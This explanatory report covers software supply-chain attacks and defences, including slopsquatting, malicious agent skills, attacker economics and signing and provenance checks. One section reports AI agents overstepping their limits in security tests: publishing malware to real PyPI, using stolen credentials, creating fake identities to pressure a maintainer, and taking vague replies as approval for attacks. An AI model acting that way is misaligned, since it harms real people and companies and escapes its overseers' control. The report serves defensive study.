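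Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the package names in their 199,840 answers against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had the second-highest rate, 4.8%, but was no longer far from the commercial models. All five rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024, and the small improvement may not be real. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python program can load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. Fixing this and similar errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The 2024 figures may contain some of the same errors, since Churilov took the method of extracting names from the 2024 study.

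All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models at once. More than half of the 104 are one character away from a real package. But outsiders can't register all of them. PyPI told Churilov that its naming rules left only 41 names on an earlier, longer list available to register.

There is much less evidence that attackers exploit these names. Of 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 within about six months. One of the resulting packages contained malware, which npm removed, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others or establish why they were registered. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, though whoever uploaded it may simply have been typosquatting. Amazon lists slopsquatting among the techniques attackers now use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's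 *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks*. None of this evidence identifies a victim who installed malware because a model had suggested it.

Checking that a package exists works as a defence only until an attacker registers the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on the user's computer. Half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to PyPI packages that were low-quality imitations of well-known projects.

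### Tools and skills for agents

Users extend their agents with tool servers and skills. A tool server is a program that lets an agent do something new, such as send email or search a database. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with example code, that an agent reads when a task requires it. People publish both online for others to download by name, much like packages, and attackers can use the same tricks with look-alike names and malicious updates.

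Skills add a problem that ordinary packages don't have, because an agent may follow instructions written in plain English. A skill can contain no malicious program but include instructions to install one. An agent that follows them acts with whatever access its user has given it.

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security documented a malicious tool server, an npm package called postmark-mcp that let agents send email through the Postmark email service. Postmark had not made the package. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but the next one also sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the attacker controlled. The emails still reached their intended recipients, so neither the agent nor its user had an obvious sign that anything was wrong.

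Researchers have demonstrated other attacks of this kind. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) cites one that hid malicious code in a skill's examples and another that used a skill to steer the agent towards an attacker's package. In a third, researchers edited a project's setup instructions so that an agent would install a package with a misspelt name or one from an untrusted registry.

### YUL: checking packages as the agent chooses them

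Sharma and colleagues built YUL to stop coding agents from using outdated packages. Agents often write down a version they remember from their training data, which may have flaws that a later release fixed. YUL intercepts the agent's change to the project's list of dependencies and looks up each package in its registry. It blocks the change in three cases:

- The agent has specified an exact version that is not the latest.
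- The agent has specified a range that excludes the latest version.
- The package does not exist.

YUL then reports what to fix, and the agent tries again. The check runs in the software around the model, so an agent can't skip it by ignoring an instruction.

The team wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six systems for sharing code, including npm, PyPI and GitHub Actions (GitHub's build service). Each task asked for a feature without naming a package. Two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did every task three times with YUL and three times without. Without YUL, Opus chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39%. With YUL, the agents corrected 91 of 96 outdated choices.

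GitHub Actions accounts for much of the problem. It has no install command that looks up the newest version, so both agents wrote version labels from memory, and the labels were outdated every time. Excluding those runs lowers the rates without YUL to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose an outdated version on npm or PyPI, where most of the attacks of 2025 and 2026 took place.

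DeepSeek sometimes mistook YUL's advice for an attack. YUL recommended versions newer than anything in the model's training data, and in 11 runs DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that someone might have planted the message to manipulate it. It usually checked and accepted the advice, but in two runs it never did. Such suspicion is useful against a malicious skill, so training it away could make the agent easier to attack.

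YUL's rule also has a drawback. During the three hours when the malicious axios release was the newest version, YUL would have rejected the previous, clean one and directed the agent to install the malicious one. A cooldown would have helped here, though Sharma and colleagues treat cooldowns mainly as a delay that leaves known flaws in place. On GitHub Actions, YUL recommends a hash instead of a version label. A pipeline that already used one would have been safe when TeamPCP moved Trivy's labels in March.

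The evidence on invented names is limited because the main test measured only outdated versions. In a separate trial, the team told an agent to add a package that did not exist and not to look it up. The agent obeyed, and YUL blocked the change. YUL would not have blocked it if an attacker had already registered the name.

### What Amazon observed in North Korean attacks

On 29 July 2026, Amazon attributed attacks on four npm packages to a single North Korean group, which security firms call Sapphire Sleet. The attacks hit typo-crypto in March 2025, chalk and debug that September, and axios in March 2026. Others had already linked the axios attack to the group, but MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open-Source Software Attacks* reports that the link to the other three was new.

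Amazon inferred this with "medium confidence" from evidence in the attacks, including reused code, similar methods and the servers that controlled the malware. Amazon lists install scripts among the shared methods, but that doesn't match chalk and debug, where the code did its harm in browsers. Amazon also suspects that typo-crypto was a trial run, because few people downloaded it.

Fake packages used to be recognizable by their clumsy language and thin documentation, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary, *Amazon связала взломы популярных библиотек с открытым кодом*. Amazon says attackers can now generate thousands of lines of coherent code, a convincing description, a plausible history of changes and invented developers. It also expects attackers to hide instructions in packages to mislead AI systems that check for malware, but does not report having seen this.

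None of these statements ties AI to the four attacks, and the methods that link those attacks don't require it. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) therefore has a headline that goes further than the published evidence. Still, AI could matter most for slow attacks like the one on XZ Utils, because a model that could make useful contributions for years would let attackers repeat Jia Tan's patient approach with little human effort.

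### Attacks by agents during tests

In the summer of 2026, two organisations found that agents had attacked real people or companies during security tests. One of the organisations later studied the behaviour in a simulation. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do, but other test conditions differed.

| | Package on PyPI | Pressure on a maintainer | Simulated attacks |
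|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| **Internet access** | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | None |
| **Limits in the instructions** | None on where to look | Permitted networks named, some systems excluded | In a later version, only listed local systems allowed |
| **Result** | 15 real systems ran the package | The maintainer refused the code | Attack completed in 29.2% of runs |

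Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first case. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access. Mythos 5 found that the fictional company's setup instructions for programmers named a PyPI package that did not exist. It then published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, much as Birsan had registered companies' private package names in 2021.

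The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. At least one of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company, which installs new packages automatically to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from that system and used them to access the company's database, although it had not chosen the company as a target.

Anthropic first explained Mythos 5's behaviour by saying the model had believed it was in a simulation, but withdrew that explanation after rerunning the model from points in the original record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The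 newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the second case in *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, published in August 2026. An agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. The tactic resembles the pressure on Lasse Collin, but all the agents' activity took place within four days in July.

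AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about a fifth, therefore included at least one such action. This is not a reliable rate for supply-chain attacks, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. The runs also were not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

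The test set-up explains part of the behaviour. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but AISI had not explicitly ruled out deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI has no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

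AISI reported on the third case on 28 September, after testing GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed local systems.

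These percentages don't predict how often Astra would attack a real project. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made it more likely to try an unusual approach. A completed attack also required a simulated reviewer to accept the malicious code, whereas the real maintainer in July had refused. AISI's main concern is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior.

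OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results can be true because OpenAI measured behaviour in everyday programming, while AISI gave the models a hacking task and counted completed attacks. Completing an attack depends on skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model could complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to start one.

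## Why attack a supplier instead of the target?

An attacker who wants to rob a thousand companies can break into them one at a time, or corrupt a package that they all install. Corrupting the package takes far less work per victim and can also get the attacker into companies that are hard to enter directly. But once someone discovers a malicious release, the registry can remove it for everyone at once.

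### The attacker's profit

For an attacker who steals something from each machine and leaves, the profit is

installs per hour × hours until removal × share of machines with something worth taking × average value of each theft − cost of the attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious release gets 5,000 installs an hour and stays up for 40 minutes, so about 3,333 machines install it. If 2% of them hold something worth stealing, the attacker can steal from about 67 machines. At $150 per machine, that brings in about $10,000. If the attack costs $4,000 to prepare, the profit is about $6,000.

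By going through the supplier, the attacker has spent about $60 on each useful machine, which makes the machines worth robbing. Breaking into them individually would probably cost more than $150 each, so nobody would bother.

The gain grows by $250 a minute, so the attacker breaks even after 16 minutes and loses money if the registry removes the release sooner. But an attacker who plans to try repeatedly cares about the average profit. If registries removed half of such releases after 10 minutes and half after 70, the attacker would lose $1,500 on each quick removal and make $13,500 on each slow one, so the average profit would still be $6,000.

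Attacks differ widely in how many machines they reach and what share of those machines are worth robbing. The malicious versions of chalk and debug got millions of downloads, but they stole only cryptocurrency payments, so the share worth robbing was tiny. LiteLLM had fewer users, but many of them kept valuable keys on the machine where they installed it. Raising the share from 2% to 20% is worth as much to a thief as ten times the installs, and probably attracts less attention.

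The value of each theft is the hardest number to find. In August 2026 Australian authorities charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. Waqas (2026), in *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks*, reports that the attacks exposed over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. The group's income can't be calculated from these figures, since a credential is worthless once its owner has cancelled it. *Mini Shai-Hulud*, an analysis by the internet infrastructure company Akamai, reports that a ransomware group called Vect had announced a partnership with TeamPCP. One large ransom could earn more than reselling thousands of passwords, so the average value of a theft may depend on a few victims.

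The arrests also point to the risk of prison, which the formula leaves out. Hackers who work for their own government from their own country have much less reason to worry about it.

### When one theft pays for the next

Attackers can add to the profit by using stolen publishing credentials to compromise further projects. If each compromised project leads to R more on average, and R is below 1, the campaign reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) projects, or two at R = 0.5. If each further project also yields $10,000 and costs almost nothing, because the malware already exists, the expected profit rises from $6,000 to $16,000.

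Spreading to other projects can make a losing attack profitable. If the registry removes each release after 12 minutes, the first project yields $3,000, which is $1,000 less than the attack cost. If each compromised project leads to an average of 0.5 more (R = 0.5), the campaign yields $6,000, a $2,000 profit. At R = 1 or above, the campaign sustains itself until R falls. Quick removal reduces the yield from each project and also lowers R, because the malware has less time to find publishing credentials.

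Automation lets attackers publish malicious packages quickly. On 19 May 2026, attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. In August, another worm, ChainDrop, hit over 400 packages with a combined two billion monthly installs, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a count more than three times as high.

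Two billion installs a month is about 2.7 million an hour, but using that rate in the profit formula would overstate the attacker's gain. Build servers install the same packages repeatedly, and an attacker gains little by stealing from the same server twice. Lockfiles also keep many projects on older, clean versions.

### Many victims for minutes or a few for months

An attacker can also make more money or learn more secrets by staying hidden longer. Suppose each machine where the malicious code is active has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of exposing the attack. Code active on 3,333 machines will last about three hours on average, while code active on only ten will last about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. In both cases, the attacker gets an average of 10,000 machine-hours before discovery.

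An attacker who wants to steal passwords needs only seconds on each machine, so it makes sense to infect as many machines as possible. Reading a ministry's email as it arrives takes weeks of access to a few particular machines, and activity on any others only adds to the risk of detection. The SolarWinds intruders took this second, selective approach and exploited only a few of the customers who had downloaded their code.

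The example understates the spy's risk of being caught, because it assumes that all machines are equally likely to expose the attack. The most valuable targets often have the best security staff. FireEye, one of the victims of the SolarWinds attack, exposed it.

Some malware combines the two approaches. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes a worm from February that hid in 19 look-alike npm packages. It stole cryptocurrency keys within seconds of installation, then waited 48 to 96 hours before searching the machine more thoroughly. It skipped the wait on build servers, presumably because many of them exist only for one job.

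### What states and criminals want

The best-known collection of state attacks is in *Breaking trust*, a report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. It analyses 115 incidents from the decade to 2020 and links 27 of them, almost a quarter, to states. But 33 of the 115 are flaws that researchers disclosed before anyone was known to have used them, so states were behind about a third of the 82 actual attacks.

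China accounted for eleven of the 27 attacks and Russia for five. Eight of the Chinese attacks used hijacked updates, and all eleven stole data or could have done so. Three of the five Russian attacks targeted the energy sector. Attacks on open-source packages usually came from criminals who wanted data or payment details, and people generally discovered these attacks quickly.

The way the researchers collected the incidents exaggerates the contrast between stealthy spies and hurried criminals. They relied on public reports, and they warn that their sample is not random and underrepresents attacks in poorer countries. It also cannot include attacks that nobody has found, so the true number of state attacks could be much higher.

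Circularity is also a problem. ODNI's *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, notes that an attack's complexity and the resources behind it often implicate a state. If investigators treat sophistication as a sign of state involvement, state attacks will look sophisticated in any dataset built on their conclusions.

The Atlantic Council's *Software Supply Chain Security* (2023) expands the dataset to 250 entries, 168 of them attacks, but even this version predates the npm worms. The 2020 version contains only one attack linked to North Korea, a 2013 attack that knocked South Korean government websites offline. Investigators have since blamed North Korean hackers for the axios attack, which was fast, noisy and apparently meant to make money. Russia's NotPetya attack of 2017 was also noisy, because it was meant to destroy. An attacker's aim is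 therefore a better guide to the method than whether the attacker works for a government.

### Why a few packages reach most users

When a popular framework starts using a small utility, everything built on the framework also depends on the utility. A few such decisions can put an obscure package into a large part of the world's software.

In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) measured the reach of the 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. A package's reach is the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or transitively. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, or about a fifth to a quarter of the registry. The paper reports an average reach of about 230. That figure may be too high, because average reach should equal the average number of transitive dependencies, which the paper gives as 80.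 With either average, each of the top five reached more than 500 times as many packages as the average package.

Control over publishing was just as concentrated. Twenty maintainers together could reach more than half of all packages. The number of maintainers who could each reach over 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018, so deceiving one of them could be enough for a very large attack.

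Attackers don't always choose the package with the greatest reach. In 2018, event-stream reached 5,466 other packages, and 1,165 packages had at least as much reach. But the attacker gained control of event-stream just by asking, and needed to reach only the users of one bitcoin wallet.

More recent data from PyPI show similar concentration. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) models how better or worse maintenance of one package would affect the others. About 80% of the total effect came from roughly 720 of the 718,750 packages, or 0.1%. The paper does not model attacks, but a malicious release can spread through the same dependencies.

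The ranking of packages by importance in the dependency network had a correlation of only 0.31 with their ranking by downloads, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Someone who protected only the most downloaded packages would therefore miss many that a large number of other packages depend on.

Users can also view the same network from their end by counting the packages one project brings in. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) counts them for 50 popular projects in each of ten ecosystems. The table shows five of these ecosystems, with the average number of packages per project and the number of transitive dependencies per direct dependency.

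| Ecosystem | Packages per project | Transitive per direct, mean | Transitive per direct, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 83.7 | 4.32 | 0.96 |
| Maven (Java) | 80.3 | 24.70 | 4.00 |
| Go Modules (Go) | 34.9 | 4.48 | 1.67 |
| PyPI (Python) | 10.2 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| CocoaPods (Apple software) | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

An attacker cares more about the total number of packages that could carry malicious code into a project than about how many each direct dependency brings in, and npm and Maven are almost equal in that total. Arafat concludes that Maven deserves more attention than npm because each direct dependency brings in so many others, but this comparison is misleading. The npm figures include packages that only a project's own developers need, while the Maven figures include only those used to compile or run the software. Counting the extra packages as direct dependencies lowers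 npm's ratio.

Having few dependencies also gives limited protection. A typical Python project in the sample had only about ten packages, but LiteLLM's users were Python programmers too, and attackers needed just one bad package to reach them.

### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that most attackers avoid the work of exploiting every serious flaw they can find. Many security standards assume that attackers will eventually exploit them all. Writing an exploit, a program that uses a particular flaw, takes a lot of work, but reusing one that works takes almost none. Attackers are therefore likely to keep using an old exploit until it no longer earns them enough.

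A simplified example with invented numbers shows why they might wait so long. An exploit works on 100,000 machines, and every month owners fix a tenth of those still vulnerable. The attacker plans one more campaign, which will earn $1 from each machine it infects. A new exploit that works on all 100,000 would cost $50,000 to write. At first it would earn nothing extra. It becomes worth writing only when the old one has stopped working on more than 50,000 machines, which takes seven months.

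The full model also accounts for how much attackers prefer money now to money later. It predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and usually wait more than 100 days before adding another exploit.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines and found that the later attack usually exploited the same flaw as the earlier one. A new flaw became the more likely choice only after about 800 days. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

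One apparent exception fits the theory well. Attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, but the second exploit was mostly a copy of the first, so it took very little work to write.

Other results are less convincing. The model predicts that attackers should almost never turn to a second flaw in the same version of a program, but in server software they did so about as often as they turned to a flaw in a different version. The model explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Attackers might also reuse exploits because few people can write them, though Allodi and colleagues point out that many sellers compete in the underground market.

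The data are from 2013 or earlier and describe accidental flaws, which owners may take months to fix. A malicious release usually disappears within hours, and a publishing credential stops working once its owner revokes it. A supply-chain attacker therefore can't keep using the same opening for years, but can reuse the malware and the general method.

The worms of 2025 and 2026 fit this version of the theory. Akamai found that the May 2026 wave spread from package to package in essentially the same way as the original Shai-Hulud, and TechRadar described ChainDrop in August as another variant. Copying has also become easier, because the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the day after the TanStack attack. Still, published reports probably exaggerate how much attackers reuse code, because investigators often link attacks by their shared code, and an attacker who wrote new code each time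 would look like several attackers.

Shai-Hulud's method of entry changed sooner than the Symantec data would suggest. Every earlier wave of the worm had begun with a stolen credential, according to Akamai, but the May wave began with a pull request to TanStack, only eight months after the worm first appeared. A work-averse attacker would have had good reason to switch, because TanStack no longer kept a long-lived npm credential to steal. The attackers kept old methods that still worked. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the malicious Mistral AI packages used the same kind of install script as the SAP packages had in April. Starting with a pull request was new for this worm, but the earlier Ultralytics attack had begun the same way.

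## Which defences stop which attacks?

Most defences check one fact about a release, such as who signed it or where it came from, so an attack that leaves that fact unchanged gets through. The table shows how well ten defences stop four ways of getting malicious code into software. "Sometimes" means the defence stops only some attacks of that kind. Signatures, attestations and rebuilds help only if someone checks them, and many users don't.

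| Defence | Look-alike or confused name | Stolen credential | Attacker's code in the build | Malicious maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Provenance attestation | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Isolated builds | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Trusted publishing | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Human approval of each release | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
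| Independent rebuild from source | No | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Bill of materials | No | No | No | No |
| Install scripts off | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Separate jobs, minimal permissions | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Complete credential rotation | No | Sometimes | No | No |

Okafor and colleagues recommend combining several defences, since every real one has gaps. They note that in theory a perfect defence at any one stage would be enough, because an attack has to pass through every stage from the first break-in to the final victim.

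### Signatures

To sign a package, the publisher's software computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The user still has to decide whether to trust that person. Schmid and colleagues point out that software can't make this decision, because a valid signature doesn't show that the key belongs to a legitimate maintainer. Someone who uploads a look-alike package can sign it too. The malicious versions of Orion and CCleaner both carried valid signatures from the products' makers.

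A signature helps against an attacker who can upload a release but can't sign it. The maintainer therefore has to keep the signing key separate from the publishing credential and protect it for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, removes the need for a permanent key. A person or build pipeline uses an existing account, such as a GitHub account, to prove its identity and gets a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records the identity and signature in a public log, where maintainers can look for signatures they didn't make. But an attacker who controls the account can still sign as its owner.

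npm also signs every release with its own key, which may seem to make the maintainer's signature unnecessary. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that it is still needed because many users get packages from somewhere other than the registry. Companies run their own copies of registries, for example, and some organisations carry software by hand into networks with no internet connection. The registry's protections don't automatically follow the package there.

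### Attestations and the SLSA levels

A signature identifies who released a file, while a provenance attestation describes how and where someone built it. The main standard for attestations is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a set of guidelines that industry groups maintain. An attestation contains the artefact's hash and names the build platform, the source repository and the build process. The specification, SLSA's *Build*, defines four levels:

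- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the artefact was made. Anyone can forge it, but it helps to catch honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform that creates and signs the record itself. This protects against changes made after the build.
- Level 3 also requires the platform to stop builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps. This protects against tampering during the build.

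Suppose the weather app's pipeline downloads a new version of its date-formatting package, with an attestation. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification recommends roughly these checks:

1. The signature on the attestation comes from a build platform that the firm recognises.
2. The hash in the attestation matches the downloaded file.
3. The firm trusts that platform up to the level it requires.
4. The source repository, build process and settings are the ones the firm expects for this package.

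The last check is the hardest, because the firm has to know which values to expect. It can accept the first version it sees and look for changes later, or get the expected values from the maintainer. This is easier in Go, because a package's name is the location of its source code.

These checks catch an attacker who builds a malicious release on a private computer and uploads it with a stolen credential. Without them, someone has to notice that something is wrong. For example, an attacker took over the Python package ctx after the maintainer's email domain expired. Schmid and colleagues describe how developers became suspicious because a new release had appeared although the source code had not changed for years.

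Requiring attestations stops some attacks that use confusing names, but not all. If an outsider registers the name of a firm's private package, the firm can reject the fake by requiring an attestation from its own repository, which the outsider can't produce. This doesn't protect a programmer who types "diango" instead of "django", because the fake package can have a truthful attestation that points to its own source code.

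SLSA also lists event-stream as an attack that attestations could have prevented, because the malicious code in its new dependency was missing from the public source. That is true of the attack as it happened, but a malicious maintainer who expects the check can put the code in the public source and hope that nobody reads it. An artefact's SLSA level doesn't cover its dependencies, so a Level 3 application can contain packages with no attestation.

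### How many packages have attestations?

npm introduced attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found them on at least one release of 43% of the npm packages in a sample and 40% of the PyPI packages. The sample favoured packages that publish often, so the shares for the whole registries are probably lower. On Maven Central, the main registry for Java, 99% of the sampled packages had a signature. Maven requires one, but the records that Santos-Grueiro queried there contained no provenance.

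Too many packages lack attestations for users to reject every release without one, but users can reject a release that lacks one if earlier releases of the same package had it. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has offered this option. Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, and 16 would not install. Of those, 14 failed because of a single old security fix that someone had published by hand for the semver package. Of 4,516 public repositories that had turned the rule on, 994 had made an exception for that fix.

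The rule also misses most attacks. Santos-Grueiro found that only 17.5% of the npm packages attacked since April 2023 had earlier releases with the kind of evidence it needs. In a closer study of 12 attacks, the rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence to 15 of those 17. They had no reason to add it then, because few users were checking. If many more projects adopted the rule, attackers would probably adapt.

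### Why TanStack's malicious releases had valid attestations

In the attack on TanStack in May 2026, the attacker's code ran inside the project's release job and stole the job's short-lived token. It used the token to sign through Sigstore as TanStack, so the attestations correctly named the repository, job and branch that had produced the packages. An attestation shows which process built an artefact, but not whether an attacker's code ran during it.

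Some reports said that the malicious packages met SLSA Level 3. SLSA (2026) replied that npm's attestations meet only Level 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from one another. TanStack's release job had loaded files that the attacker's pull request had left in a shared cache. Under Level 3, a platform must stop builds from planting files in one another's caches and from reaching the platform's signing secrets.

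SLSA's maintainers blame the build level, not the standard. Their argument is convincing for this attack, although they have an interest in making it. A Level 3 platform would have blocked the route through the cache. It would not have corrected the setting that gave an outsider's pull request the project's permissions, which an attacker could have used to steal other credentials. Level 3 also depends on the platform being uncompromised. If intruders control the build server, as they did at SolarWinds, the platform may sign whatever they want.

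On GitHub, developers who want Level 3 have to use a shared build process instead of writing their own. They then depend on whoever controls that process, which reduces their risk only if that person protects it better than they would protect their own.

SLSA suggests a simpler check, an alert when a release comes from a failed job, which would have exposed the TanStack attack within minutes. Both jobs that published malicious packages failed because the malware had broken the project's tests. Such releases are unusual, and the alert would take little effort to set up. However, an attacker who tested the malware more carefully could avoid triggering it.

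### Who can publish?

Trusted publishing replaces a stored credential with one that the pipeline obtains for each release. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and release job may publish the package. When that job runs, its build service gives it a signed proof of identity, which the registry checks before issuing a short-lived token. A malicious scanner therefore has no stored publishing credential to steal. Trusted publishing does not stop malicious code that runs inside the release job, as happened to TanStack, or an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account and publishes by hand.

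The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that more than 50,000 PyPI projects now use trusted publishing and that this method accounts for over 20% of file uploads, so most uploads still seem to depend on some other credential.

Since the first Shai-Hulud worm, GitHub has limited what a stolen npm credential can do:

- In November 2025 it capped the life of tokens that can publish packages at 90 days, and required two-factor authentication for new ones by default, as GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) explains. Pipelines could still opt out, because no person is present to enter a code.
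- In December it revoked an older class of tokens. A maintainer who logs in from the command line now gets a session that expires after two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).
- In May 2026 it added staged publishing, in which a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication.
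- By the end of July, tokens exempt from two-factor authentication could no longer create more tokens, add maintainers or change a package's trusted-publishing settings. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) describes these powers as one of the registry's largest weaknesses, because one leaked token could be enough to take over an account.
- Around January 2027, GitHub expects to stop these tokens from publishing directly. Until then, a thief with one can still release malware.

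Staged publishing adds the most protection, because a person must approve an automated release before it goes public. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining it with trusted publishing and allowing the pipeline only to submit releases to the staging queue. If TanStack had been able to do this on 11 May, the stolen token could only have put the 84 malicious versions in the queue, where the maintainers would presumably have questioned them.

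Approval works less well when the release looks normal. SolarWinds' staff would have approved the infected Orion update because they expected to publish a new version. An attacker may also be able to steal the approval, as happened at LiteLLM in October 2026. npm's approval requires a fresh two-factor check, which is harder to steal than a token but can still be phished. In 2025, Josh Junon typed a one-time code into a fake npm website.

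### PyPI's 14-day rule

A release on PyPI can consist of several files, such as one for each operating system or Python version. Maintainers used to be able to add files to a release at any time, so an attacker with a stolen credential could have added a malicious file to a version that was years old. Some users who had deliberately stayed on that version would then have installed it.

In July 2026 PyPI began to reject new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attacks that exploited the ability to add files to old releases, probably because attackers had not noticed it. Discussion of the change began in January 2024 but stalled because some projects added files to old releases when a new version of Python came out. It resumed after the attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx in March 2026. PyPI's staff then checked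 the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had added a file for the latest Python, 3.14, more than 14 days after a release. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead.

PyPI made this change before the weakness was known to have harmed anyone, and the count of affected projects helped settle a debate of more than two years. The rule doesn't stop attackers from publishing a new version, as they did in both LiteLLM attacks. PyPI also warns users not to rely on the rule yet, because it hasn't formally defined when a release is closed.

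### Rebuilding from source

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and follows the same steps gets an identical file. An independent party, or rebuilder, can repeat the build on separate machines and compare the results. If the official file differs, someone may have tampered with it. This comparison would have worked against SolarWinds' intruders, who changed the code only while the company's server was building it. SolarWinds later started a project based on reproducible builds, according to Okafor and colleagues.

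Users can also install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original. An attacker who poisoned TanStack's cache would then have gained nothing from those users, because the rebuilder doesn't share the cache. But users have to trust the rebuilder, or compare copies from several rebuilders who are unlikely to be compromised together. Many programs also need changes before their builds are reproducible, since the finished file may contain the time of the build or the names of folders on the build machine.

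The result of a rebuild check also depends on which source is used. The script that activated the XZ Utils backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public repository. A rebuild from the repository would therefore have produced a different file, while a rebuild from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor. If Jia Tan had put the script in the repository, the rebuild from the repository would have matched too. Rebuilding shows only that a file came from a certain source, so someone still has to read that source to check for malicious code.

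### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. It lists malicious versions the same way as clean ones and blocks neither, so it has a row of "No" in the table. It helps once a problem is discovered. A firm with an accurate list for each product could have searched for Log4j and started repairs on the day Log4Shell became public.

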